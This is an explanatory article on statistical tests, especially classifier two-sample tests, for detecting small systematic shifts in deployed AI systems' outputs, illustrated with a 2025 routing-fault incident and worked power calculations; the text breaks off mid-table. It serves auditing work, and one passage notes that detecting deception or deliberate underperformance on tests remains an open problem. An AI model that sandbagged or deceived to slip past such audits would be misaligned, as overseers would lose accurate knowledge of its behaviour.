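# Statistical classifiers for detecting small systematic deviations in AI system behaviour

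## What it means for an AI system's behaviour to shift

Companies that serve AI systems over the internet change them often and do not always announce it. They retrain a model, compress it to make it cheaper to run, reword the instructions that precede every conversation, or move it to different hardware. Any of these changes can alter what the system writes. To find out whether it has, an auditor or the company itself can compare recent outputs with outputs from a version they trust. A reader can quickly notice a large change, but a small systematic one, which makes a few answers in a thousand worse or every answer slightly shorter, is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between answers, so finding it is a statistical problem. One approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into classes, on the two sets of outputs. If it can tell which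 version produced outputs it was not trained on more accurately than by guessing, the system's behaviour has shifted.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such shift in unusual detail. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for its language model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured those servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words and word fragments) at once, and users whose requests went there got worse answers. The fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September. By then, roughly 30% of the people who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had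 sent at least one message that reached a wrong server.

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. The company says its evaluations did not capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August with different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random inconsistency. Privacy controls also limited how much of the relevant conversations engineers could read. The remedies Anthropic announced included evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and evaluations that run continuously on the production systems. Running evaluations in production matters as much as making them more sensitive, because an evaluation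 whose requests are routed correctly cannot detect a routing fault, however sensitive it is.

### The system as a distribution of outputs

An AI system's behaviour shifts when the probability distribution over its outputs for a given input changes. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the serving software draws one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A prompt x can therefore lead to many outputs y, each with a probability P(y|x), "the probability of y given x". Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat the whole system as a map from an input to a probability distribution over outputs.

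"System" has to mean everything between the prompt and the answer, because behaviour can change while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a second wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the models. One was an addition to the standing instructions that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they ran a broader set and removed lines from the instructions one at a time.

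Since each answer is a random draw, two single answers cannot be compared to any purpose. Suppose an auditor asks the same question in May and in June and receives different replies. As Rauba and colleagues point out, the difference may be nothing more than the luck of two draws from an unchanged distribution. An obvious remedy is to remove the randomness. The temperature T is a setting that controls it: the software divides the model's raw score for each token by T before converting scores to probabilities,

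P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

so that a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature zero the software simply takes that token every time. On paper the output is then fixed.

Even at temperature zero, a language model can give different outputs for the same input. In the experiments of *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini did so roughly a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, less than a tenth of the time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain the cause in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server handles in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference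 can swap them, and the text diverges from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change between identical runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 change appreciably. When Kübler and colleagues ran one model twice with the same command on some 25,000 benchmark questions, 1.3% of the scores changed from right to wrong or the reverse. An auditor who treated any changed answer as evidence of a changed system would raise an alarm even when the system had not changed.

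So the comparison has to be between samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, set it up like this. The auditor fixes a distribution π over a set of m prompts and a maximum output length. For the reference sample, the outputs that come from the baseline system, the auditor draws N prompts from π and for each one an output from P(y|x). For the monitored sample the auditor does the same with the system under test, whose distribution is Q(y|x). Each observation is a pair (x, y), and the claim that nothing has shifted reads

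π(x) P(y|x) = π(x) Q(y|x) for every x and y.

Both sides of the comparison use the same prompt distribution π, and Gao and colleagues also require the same decoding settings, such as the temperature. Without these conditions, a test can detect a real difference in outputs that doesn't come from a change in the system. If the reference prompts came from programmers on a weekday and the monitored prompts from schoolchildren on a Sunday, the outputs would differ even if the model had not changed. Settings also affect the outputs. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) compared the toxicity of a Llama 3 model's outputs under different sampling parameters and found a distance of 0.0038, a twentieth of the 0.076 they found for a version tuned to refuse less. Using the same π also limits what a test can establish, since equal behaviour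 over π doesn't show that behaviour is equal on prompts outside π.

This notation makes the difficulty of the August fault plain. Write F(y|x) for the distribution of answers from the wrong servers. At the start of the incident users were sampling from

Q(y|x) = 0.992 P(y|x) + 0.008 F(y|x).

For the same mix of requests, the frequency of any property of the answers an auditor chose to count (errors, refusals, answers that contain a semicolon) could not have changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. How the auditor collected answers would also have mattered, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. A thousand answers from one long session would have come mostly from a single server, good or bad, and would have carried far less information than a thousand answers from separate sessions.

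### How a two-sample test decides

A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether two samples came from the same distribution. It starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has shifted. The analyst computes a test statistic from the samples, a single number that tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The simplest example is the gap between the two samples' averages. This number is rarely exactly zero even when nothing has shifted, so the analyst works out how large it gets by chance alone and reports a shift only if the observed value is larger than chance would usually produce.

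A test can report a shift that does not exist or miss one that does. The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the probability of the first error. The analyst sets it in advance, most often at 5%, which Kübler and colleagues note is only a convention. Power is the probability that the test detects a shift that exists. The analyst cannot set power directly, because it depends on the size of the shift, the number of outputs collected and how well the chosen statistic fits the kind of shift that occurred. A test with low power will usually report no shift whether or not there is one, so a negative result is reassuring only when the test's power is known.

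Analysts usually report the outcome as a p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if nothing has shifted. At the 5% level, a p-value below 0.05 triggers an alarm. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the system is unchanged.

To compute a p-value one must know how the statistic behaves when nothing has shifted, and for text there is seldom a formula. The permutation test gets around this with the data already in hand. If the null hypothesis holds, the labels "reference" and "monitored" are arbitrary, since every output came from the same source and any assignment of labels was as likely as any other. (The technical name for this condition is exchangeability.) The procedure that Rauba and colleagues use runs as follows:

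1. Pool the k reference outputs and the k monitored outputs, and compute the statistic with the true labels.
2. Deal the 2k outputs at random into two new groups of k, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the second step B times, and count how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the true one.
4. Report p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

If 12 of 999 shuffles give a value equal to or above the true one, p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013, and the test detects a shift at the 5% level. Adding one to each count includes the true labelling among the possible labellings and keeps p above zero. The analyst shuffles the outputs themselves because, if the statistic is based on similarities between pairs of outputs, shuffling those similarities directly would break the guarantee. The similarities are correlated, since each output belongs to many pairs. An alternative is to draw many fresh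 samples from the baseline system and measure how the statistic varies among them. This requires more queries, although Gao and colleagues note that permutation may have less power.

Even a move to new hardware that changes the last decimal places of a few probabilities violates a null hypothesis of exact equality, and a test with a large enough sample would detect it. Richter and colleagues therefore use the null hypothesis that the distance between the two distributions is at most ε, a tolerance the auditor chooses. They suggest setting ε to the measured size of a change that everyone accepts, such as the change in sampling parameters above. This lets others inspect the judgement about which changes matter.

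### What to measure on each output

An auditor cannot compare P and Q directly because there are too many possible outputs. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so with 25 prompts and answers of 50 tokens, the number of possible prompt-answer pairs has 257 digits. In a sample of any realistic size, most answers occur only once. The auditor must therefore reduce each output to a form that can recur, or at least be compared with others by distance, and later calculations cannot detect any difference that this reduction discards.

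Comparing answers as strings reduces them the least. Gao and colleagues get good results from a simple rule that counts the positions at which two answers match, but this rule responds to differences in wording whether or not they matter. Comparing embeddings puts more weight on meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which a doctor would treat as the same recommendation. They score each pair of answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and accept that a negative result means only that the test found no shift in meaning under this score.

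Hand-made features are properties that an analyst chooses to measure, such as length or the share of refusals. They work well for faults that someone has thought of. Another of the August 2025 bugs caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, but those tests would not have caught the routing error.

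A behaviour score is a more elaborate feature, usually the output of another model, that rates each answer from 0 to 1 on a property people care about. Richter and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score and, for translations, a score for overlap with a correct version. They compare the whole distribution of scores from the two systems, so they can detect a model that becomes more toxic on some prompts and less on others, even if its average score doesn't change. The method requires a suitable score, and they regard designing one for deception or deliberate underperformance on tests as an open problem.

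Token probabilities show how close a system came to choosing other tokens, which the text alone does not reveal. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a system the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates. These fluctuate between identical requests for the reasons given earlier, so the method averages each token's value over repeated requests. To compare two sets of requests, it uses the mean absolute difference between their averages as its statistic and calibrates it by permutation. In controlled experiments on five open models, this detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training), at about a thousandth of the cost of the alternatives.

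The method works only on endpoints that return such probabilities, which were 164 (23%) of the 710 that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from a new graphics card. A method this sensitive is most useful for deciding when to look more closely.

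### A pass-rate test with numbers

Most organisations already have the coarsest measurement, which is whether each answer passes. A test on the pass rate is a hand-chosen test, meaning that the analyst fixes the statistic before seeing the data. One advantage is that the analyst can find the required sample size with a short calculation.

Suppose the baseline system passes 80% of the time and the auditor wants to notice a fall to 78%. The pass rate in a sample of n independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/n, and for two independent samples the variances add. The auditor looks only for a fall, accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants 80% power. In the standard normal distribution 5% of the probability lies above 1.645, and 80% lies below 0.842. The number of answers needed on each side is

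n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / (0.80 − 0.78)² = 6.18 × 0.3316 / 0.0004,

or about 5,100. With that many answers the difference between the two observed pass rates has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The test sounds the alarm when the observed fall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, about 1.3 points, and if the true fall is 2 points this happens four times in five.

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting a fall of one point instead of two takes about 20,000 answers from each system. The same arithmetic can be applied to the routing fault, on the pessimistic assumption that every misrouted request failed and that the normal pass rate was 80%. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the pass rate would have dropped by 0.64 points, and an auditor would have needed about 49,000 answers from each system. With 16% misrouted, it would have dropped by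 12.8 points, and fewer than 150 answers from each would have been enough. Claude recovered from many of its mistakes, so the real requirement in early August would have been even higher, and an evaluation with a few hundred questions had no realistic chance of detecting the fault then.

An auditor needs fewer questions if both systems answer the same ones and their scores are compared question by question. Both systems tend to pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, and this shared variation cancels. Kübler and colleagues show that when the two pass rates are equal, the variance of the difference is the flip rate (the share of questions on which the two scores disagree) divided by the number of questions. If 10% of scores flip, detecting a fall from 80% to 78% takes about 1,550 questions, less than a third of the earlier figure. In a typical run, 155 scores would disagree, with 93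 going from right to wrong and 62 from wrong to right, and the test calculates how likely a fair coin would be to land at least that unevenly. On one compressed model, the method detected a drop of 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions, with a p-value below 0.0001.

More questions and better pairing don't help detect a shift that leaves the pass rate unchanged, though, and such shifts are common. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied models that had been compressed, mostly to save memory. It found that answers changed from correct to incorrect about as often as the reverse, so accuracy barely moved even though users met a noticeably different system. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that later work has related such flips to the distance between output distributions across 802 altered copies of 19 models.

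Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nobody has changed the model, and that there is no principled null hypothesis about them. In their own data, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that stores its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 matched the original's accuracy to within 0.05 points, yet 8.7% of its scores flipped, against 1.3% for a plain rerun and at most 2.8% after a change of hardware or serving software. They are right that it would be a mistake to call this model degraded, but its behaviour had plainly shifted, and that may be what matters to an auditor who certified the original.

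Equal pass rates can also hide obvious differences. Gao and colleagues compared two served versions of one Llama model on a set of programming problems, and both solved fewer than 10% of them. One version wrote incorrect code, while the other wrote nonsense, including the word "simulation" and a long row of exclamation marks.

An analyst can add more statistics, such as length, refusals, toxicity and odd characters. Each covers one more kind of shift but adds another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time when nothing has changed. If the analyst compensates by tightening each test to 0.25%, the pass-rate test above needs about 11,000 answers on each side instead of 5,100, and the tests still cover only the faults that somebody thought of. With a learned test, the analyst fits the statistic to data instead of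 choosing what to count. The most common kind trains a classifier on part of the two samples to find whatever separates them, then checks on the remaining outputs whether the separation is real.

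## The classifier two-sample test, step by step

Statisticians have long had good two-sample tests for observations that are single numbers, such as the length of an answer. These tests quickly lose power when each observation consists of hundreds of numbers, as an embedding does, because a sample of any realistic size is sparse in so many dimensions. To avoid this problem, Friedman (2003), in *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing*, proposed pooling the two samples and training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then scores how likely each observation is to have come from the first sample, and an ordinary one-dimensional test compares the two sets of scores.

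In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) studied a simpler version that uses only the classifier's accuracy on observations it was not trained on.

### The procedure

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 outputs from the baseline system and 1,000 from the system under test. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Label every reference output 0 and every monitored output 1, and pool them.
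2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part, here 1,000 outputs each.
3. Train a classifier on the training part. For any output z it returns f(z), an estimate of the probability that z has label 1.
4. For each held-out output, predict 1 if f(z) is above one half and 0 otherwise. The share of correct predictions, the accuracy, is the test statistic.
5. Compute the p-value of this accuracy.

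The analyst can use any kind of classifier, or try several and keep the best, provided the choice uses only the training data. The type of classifier affects the test's power considerably. Friedman expected nearest-neighbour methods to do well when the samples differ in most variables, and decision trees to do well when the samples differ in only a few.

For the p-value, the analyst needs to know how accuracy behaves when nothing has shifted. In that case an output's content carries no information about its label. Whatever the classifier predicts for a held-out output, the prediction is right with probability one half. As Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, put it, the verdicts are coin flips, independent of one another once the training data are fixed. The number K of correct verdicts among n held-out outputs therefore follows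 the binomial distribution,

P(K = k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. One coin flip has variance 1/4, so K has mean n/2 and variance n/4. Dividing by n gives the accuracy, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), and for large n its distribution is close to normal.

With 1,000 held-out outputs, the standard deviation is 1/(2√1000), or 1.6 percentage points. At the 5% level, the accuracy threshold for detecting a shift is 1.645 standard deviations above 50%, or 52.6%. If the classifier gets 530 right, the p-value is about 0.03.

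This calculation holds for any classifier. A bad one makes the test less likely to detect a real difference but doesn't raise its false-alarm rate. The calculation does require that no information leaks from the held-out part into training, which is harder to ensure than it sounds (a later section deals with this). An analyst who trains and tests on the same outputs cannot use the coin-flip distribution. Friedman's remedy is a permutation test that retrains the classifier after every shuffle of the labels.

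The test needs an adjustment when the two samples differ in size. If 900 of 1,000 held-out outputs come from the baseline, a classifier that always answers "baseline" is right 90% of the time without learning anything. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, compute the error rate separately for each sample and average the two. Chance performance is then 50%, whatever the proportions.

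### How many outputs the test needs

Suppose now that the distributions differ and that the trained classifier has a true accuracy of 1/2 + γ. Its observed accuracy on n held-out outputs is roughly normal around that value, with variance (1/4 − γ²)/n. The test raises an alarm when the observed accuracy exceeds 1/2 + z/(2√n), where z depends on the false-alarm rate and equals 1.645 at 5%. The probability of an alarm is the power formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab give:

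power ≈ Φ( (γ√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − γ²) ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The signal, γ√n, grows with the classifier's advantage over chance and with the square root of the number of held-out outputs. Requiring a low false-alarm rate subtracts z/2 from the signal, and a stricter rate subtracts more. The denominator is the standard deviation of a single verdict, which is almost exactly one half for small shifts.

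In the example, a classifier with a true accuracy of 53% has γ√n = 0.03 × 31.6 = 0.95 and a power of about 60%, so the auditor would miss the shift about 40% of the time. For 80% power at the 5% level, the test needs about 150 held-out outputs across both samples combined if the true accuracy is 60%, about 620 if it is 55%, 3,900 if it is 52% and 15,500 if it is 51%.

The formula also shows a trade-off in how to split the data. Training on more outputs improves the classifier and raises γ, while holding out more outputs raises n, but each output can serve only one of these purposes. Lopez-Paz and Oquab connect this trade-off to the choice of classifier. A flexible classifier can find intricate differences that a simple one misses, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer outputs for the test.

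Kim and colleagues found that, in an idealised case, the best split is to train on half the outputs and hold out the other half. In their case, the two distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped) in many dimensions and differ only in their means, the samples are of equal size, the classifier is linear, and the shift is so faint that even a perfect classifier barely beats chance. Ramdas and colleagues had earlier calculated that, for faint shifts, γ grows with the square root of the number of training outputs. The signal γ√n is therefore proportional to the square root of the product of the numbers of training and held-out outputs. With a fixed total, this product is largest when the two numbers are equal.

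Missing the optimal split loses a modest amount of signal. An auditor who trains on 80% of the outputs keeps 80% of the achievable signal, and can make up the loss by collecting a quarter more data. When a shift is obvious enough to learn from a few examples, γ soon stops rising as training data is added, and further outputs are more useful in the held-out set.

The same analysis also shows that, as the samples in this setting grow, the accuracy of even the best classifier approaches 50%, yet the test retains useful power. An accuracy of 51% is useless for sorting individual outputs, but on a large enough held-out sample it is strong evidence of a shift.

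### The best possible accuracy

However much training data the auditor collects, γ has a ceiling that depends only on the two distributions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, who use classifiers to compare road tests of self-driving cars, include a short proof. Let P and Q be the distributions of the reference and monitored outputs, and let A be the set of outputs that a classifier labels "reference". The classifier is right on a fraction P(A) of reference outputs and on a fraction 1 − Q(A) of monitored outputs. With equal numbers of each,

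accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)).

The best classifier is the one whose set A makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible, which means that A contains every output more probable under the baseline than under the monitored system. The gap it achieves is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), defined as the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outputs in common. So

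best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its true accuracy a gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance, TV ≥ 2a − 1. To allow for chance in the held-out sample, Lu and colleagues subtract a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the observed accuracy, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 outputs right, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.039 and the total variation distance is at least 0.12. This means that some set of outputs differs in frequency by at least 12 percentage points between the systems.

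An accuracy of 50% gives no upper bound on the total variation distance, because a better classifier might have found a difference. Estimating the distance by other means is also hard. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) describes total variation as difficult to estimate from finite samples and highly sensitive to fine-scale differences.

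This ceiling on accuracy would have made the August 2025 routing fault hard to detect with a classifier. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the total variation distance was at most 0.008, so accuracy could not exceed 50.4%. By the power formula, even the best possible classifier would have needed about 97,000 held-out outputs. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the ceiling was 58% and about 240 outputs would have been enough. The pass-rate test needed close to 97,000 outputs on its most pessimistic assumption, so the classifier's result is disappointing for a method meant to find any difference between the samples. Part of the difficulty comes from using accuracy as the statistic, as a simpler case shows.

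### A new behaviour in 2% of outputs

Suppose the system under test starts to recommend a particular product in 2% of its answers, which the baseline never does, and otherwise behaves as before. The total variation distance is 0.02, so the best possible accuracy is 51%. A classifier achieves this by labelling every answer with the recommendation "monitored" and every other answer "reference". It is right on all the reference outputs and on 2% of the monitored ones, which averages to 51%. With this classifier, the test needs about 15,500 held-out outputs for 80% power at the 5% level.

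Even that figure holds only for the ideal rule. A classifier that recognises the recommendations perfectly but labels all other answers at random is right on 50% of the reference outputs and 51% of the monitored ones. Its overall accuracy is 50.5%, so the test needs about 62,000 held-out outputs. A flexible classifier will probably perform somewhere between these two, because an ordinary answer is only slightly more likely to come from the baseline (50.5% to 49.5%), and accidental patterns in the training data can easily obscure such a small difference.

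Suppose the auditor instead counts recommendations in two samples of equal size. If nothing has shifted, each recommendation is equally likely to appear in either sample. The probability that five recommendations all fall in the monitored sample is then 1/2⁵, or 3.1%, which is below the 5% threshold. For four recommendations it is 6.3%, which is above it. If the monitored system recommends products in 2% of its outputs, a sample of 335 has an 80% chance of containing five or more recommendations. The auditor therefore needs 335 outputs from each system, or 670 in all. The best classifier needed 23 times as many. If the auditor knew for certain that the baseline never recommends products, a single recommendation would be enough to show a shift, and 80 monitored outputs would give an 80% chance of seeing one.

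Accuracy loses information because it gives a verdict on an ordinary answer the same weight as a verdict on a product recommendation. About 155 of the 15,500 held-out outputs contain a recommendation, and all 155 come from the monitored system. This is overwhelming evidence of a shift, since the probability of it happening without one is 1 in 2¹⁵⁵. But accuracy also counts the verdicts on about 15,345 ordinary answers, each of which has an almost even chance of being correct. This randomness gives the number of correct verdicts a standard deviation of 62. The expected surplus of correct verdicts over half is 155, which is only two and a half standard deviations and barely sufficient to detect the shift.

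Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, express this as a general rule. They look at the share of each sample that the classifier flags as "monitored". Let s be the difference between the two shares. Up to a constant and the desired error rate, a sufficient number of held-out outputs is

(1/s) × (1 + τ/s),

where τ measures how evenly the classifier divides the outputs. It is 1/4 if the classifier flags half of them and close to 0 if it flags almost none. The rule that flags only recommendations has s = 0.02 and τ = 0, which gives 50. The rule that labels ordinary answers at random has s = 0.01 and τ of about 1/4, which gives 2,600. Gerber and colleagues conclude that training for the fewest mistakes, the usual practice, is not always best for testing. They recommend seeking a classifier that flags few outputs but flags them much more often in one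 sample than in the other.

The ideal rule already does this, and its requirement of 15,500 comes from comparing its accuracy with coin tosses. If the held-out part contains equal numbers of outputs from both systems, accuracy is exactly one half plus half the difference between the shares flagged in each system. An auditor can keep the same classifier and calibrate the test by shuffling the held-out labels while keeping the two groups equal. For the ideal rule this is the same as counting recommendations, so 670 held-out outputs are enough. Shuffling helps much less when the classifier flags many ordinary answers, and statistics based on its scores can help more in that case. An auditor who has not thought of counting product recommendations still needs the training part to discover them.

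Accuracy also loses information in small samples. With n held-out outputs it can take only n + 1 values, so the test often cannot use its full permitted false-alarm rate. For example, with 20 held-out outputs, 14 correct verdicts give a p-value of 0.058 and 15 give 0.021. A test at the nominal 5% level must therefore require at least 15 correct verdicts, which lowers its actual false-alarm rate to 2.1% and reduces its power.

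Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, list this coarseness and the smaller sample left after holding data out among the reasons why accuracy tests miss differences. They demonstrated the problem on brain scans of about 200 people, each of whom heard 20 voices and 20 other sounds. They tested whether activity in each small region of the brain differed between the two kinds of sound. A linear classifier's accuracy identified 441 regions. A test that compares average activity identified 1,232, including 399 of the 441. Both tests used the same permutation scheme and error control. Nobody knows which regions truly respond to voices, and the second test is designed specifically to find differences in averages. Still, 40 trials per person is a common sample size in that field, and the choice of statistic made a large difference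 with so few trials.

### The experiments of Lopez-Paz and Oquab

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried a neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 units and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which decides by vote among the most similar training examples. More flexible versions did not perform significantly better. To check the false-alarm rate, they drew both samples from the same normal distribution, with between 25 and 10,000 observations in each, and repeated this 100 times. The false-alarm rate of every test matched the nominal 5%, apart from random variation.

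The next experiment compared a normal distribution with Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. Both were rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so comparing means or variances cannot separate them. They differ mainly in the shape of their peaks. One series of tests varied the sample size and kept the t distribution at three degrees of freedom, a low number that makes the tails heavy. Another varied the degrees of freedom and kept the sample size at 2,000. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test did worst, as expected, because it compares average ranks, which are equal here. The Kuiper test, a classical method that compares the cumulative distributions of two one-dimensional samples and needs no training, did best. The neural network came close behind, as did the mean embedding (ME) test, which compares the samples at a few locations chosen to bring out their differences. Training a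 classifier therefore had no advantage over the Kuiper test for one-dimensional data with a difference in shape.

In another experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab generated pairs (x, y) in which y followed a cosine wave in x plus noise, and compared them with pairs in which they had shuffled the y values. Each variable on its own has the same distribution in both samples, so only a test that looks at x and y together can detect the difference. The neural network needed the fewest observations, while the nearest-neighbour rule performed best when the wave oscillated rapidly. An auditor of language models faces the same problem when a system gives the same mix of answers as before but to different prompts.

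Two further experiments used real data with many dimensions. The first tested whether papers from two subject areas differ, using 5,903 papers published at the machine-learning conference NIPS between 1988 and 2015. The second compared photographs of faces with positive expressions (happy, neutral, surprised) and negative ones (afraid, angry, disgusted). The false-alarm rate was set at 1%, and each figure below is the share of 500 trials in which a test reported a difference. The table includes a full version and a faster approximate version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from average similarities within and between samples. SCF is related to the ME test. In the rows marked "same", both samples came from the same group, so every reported difference was a false alarm.

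| Comparison | Test set size | Neural network | MMD, full | MMD, fast | ME | SCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference, same | 215 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Bayesian inference / deep learning | 216 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.262 | 0.954 | 0.688 |
| Bayesian inference / learning theory | 138 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.238 | 0.990 | 0.836 |
| Bayesian inference / neuroscience | 394 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.828 |
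| Learning theory / deep learning | 149 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.500 | 0.956 | 0.656 |
| Learning theory / neuroscience | 146 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.960 | 0.590 |
| Faces, same | 201 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Faces, positive / negative | 201 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.578 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The neural network detected every difference between subject areas in every trial, with one false alarm in 500, where five would have been acceptable. On the faces, it did marginally worse than the best methods. These are good results, but the differences were large enough that anyone could tell neuroscience from learning theory after reading a few abstracts. Several methods scored close to 1.000, so the experiment can hardly rank them. It also provides little evidence about whether the test would detect a shift that affects one answer in fifty.

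Lopez-Paz and Oquab also used the test to compare real photographs of bedrooms and faces with images from generators of varying quality. When applied directly to the pixels, every test separated real from generated images almost perfectly, regardless of how good the generated images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. The tests measured how natural the images looked, and so distinguished better generators from worse ones, only when each image was represented by features from a network trained on natural photographs. Superficial differences can also dominate the test on text. If an update changes the style of quotation marks in every answer, a classifier that reads the raw characters will reach nearly 100% accuracy even if the substance of the answers is unchanged.

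## Test statistics that use the classifier's scores

Accuracy records only whether a classifier's score f(z) is above or below one half. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as one verdict of "monitored", although the first is little better than a guess and the second is close to certainty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that discarding this information greatly increases the variance of the test statistic. An auditor who keeps the scores can often detect the same shift with the same classifier and far fewer outputs.

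### Comparing average scores

The simplest statistic that uses the classifier's scores is the average score of the held-out monitored outputs minus the average score of the held-out reference outputs. Cheng and Cloninger (2019) proposed a version of it in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*. Calibrating it with a permutation test takes little computation, because the analyst runs the classifier only once on each held-out output and then shuffles the stored scores.

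Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, call the function that assigns the scores a witness function, h(z). It need not be a probability. With N held-out outputs, half from each system, they find that

power ≈ Φ(√N × SNR − z), where SNR = (mean_Q h − mean_P h) / √(2(σ_P² + σ_Q²)).

As before, z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The means and variances are of h under the baseline P and the monitored system Q, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The formula also covers accuracy, because the average of scores rounded to 0 or 1 is the share of outputs flagged as "monitored".

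Rounding scores to labels can greatly increase the number of outputs a test needs, as it does for the system that recommends a product in 2% of its answers. A classifier that recognised the recommendations perfectly but labelled ordinary answers at random needed about 62,000 held-out outputs for 80% power. Suppose its scores are 1 for a recommendation and average 0.5 for ordinary answers, with a standard deviation of 0.02 among the ordinary answers. The average score is then 0.50 for the baseline and 0.51 for the monitored system, and the formula gives about 700 outputs, close to the 670 that an auditor needs when counting recommendations directly. The requirement is this low only if the scores of ordinary answers stay near 0.5. If their standard deviation is 0.1, it rises to about 3,100.

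Cheng and Cloninger average the log odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), also called the logit, instead of f itself. The log odds are 0 when f is 0.5, 2.2 when it is 0.9 and 6.9 when it is 0.999, so scores near 0 or 1 get extra weight. Twelve invented scores show the effect:

- reference outputs: 0.42, 0.45, 0.48, 0.51, 0.53, 0.55
- monitored outputs: 0.46, 0.49, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98

There are only 924 ways to split twelve outputs into two groups of six, so checking them all gives exact p-values. The right-hand half of the table repeats the calculation after changing the last reference score from 0.55 to 0.999.

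| Statistic | Value | p-value | Value after the change | p-value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 of 12 | 0.50 | 7 of 12 | 0.50 |
| Difference in mean f | 0.27 | 0.021 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference in mean log odds | 1.74 | 0.019 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

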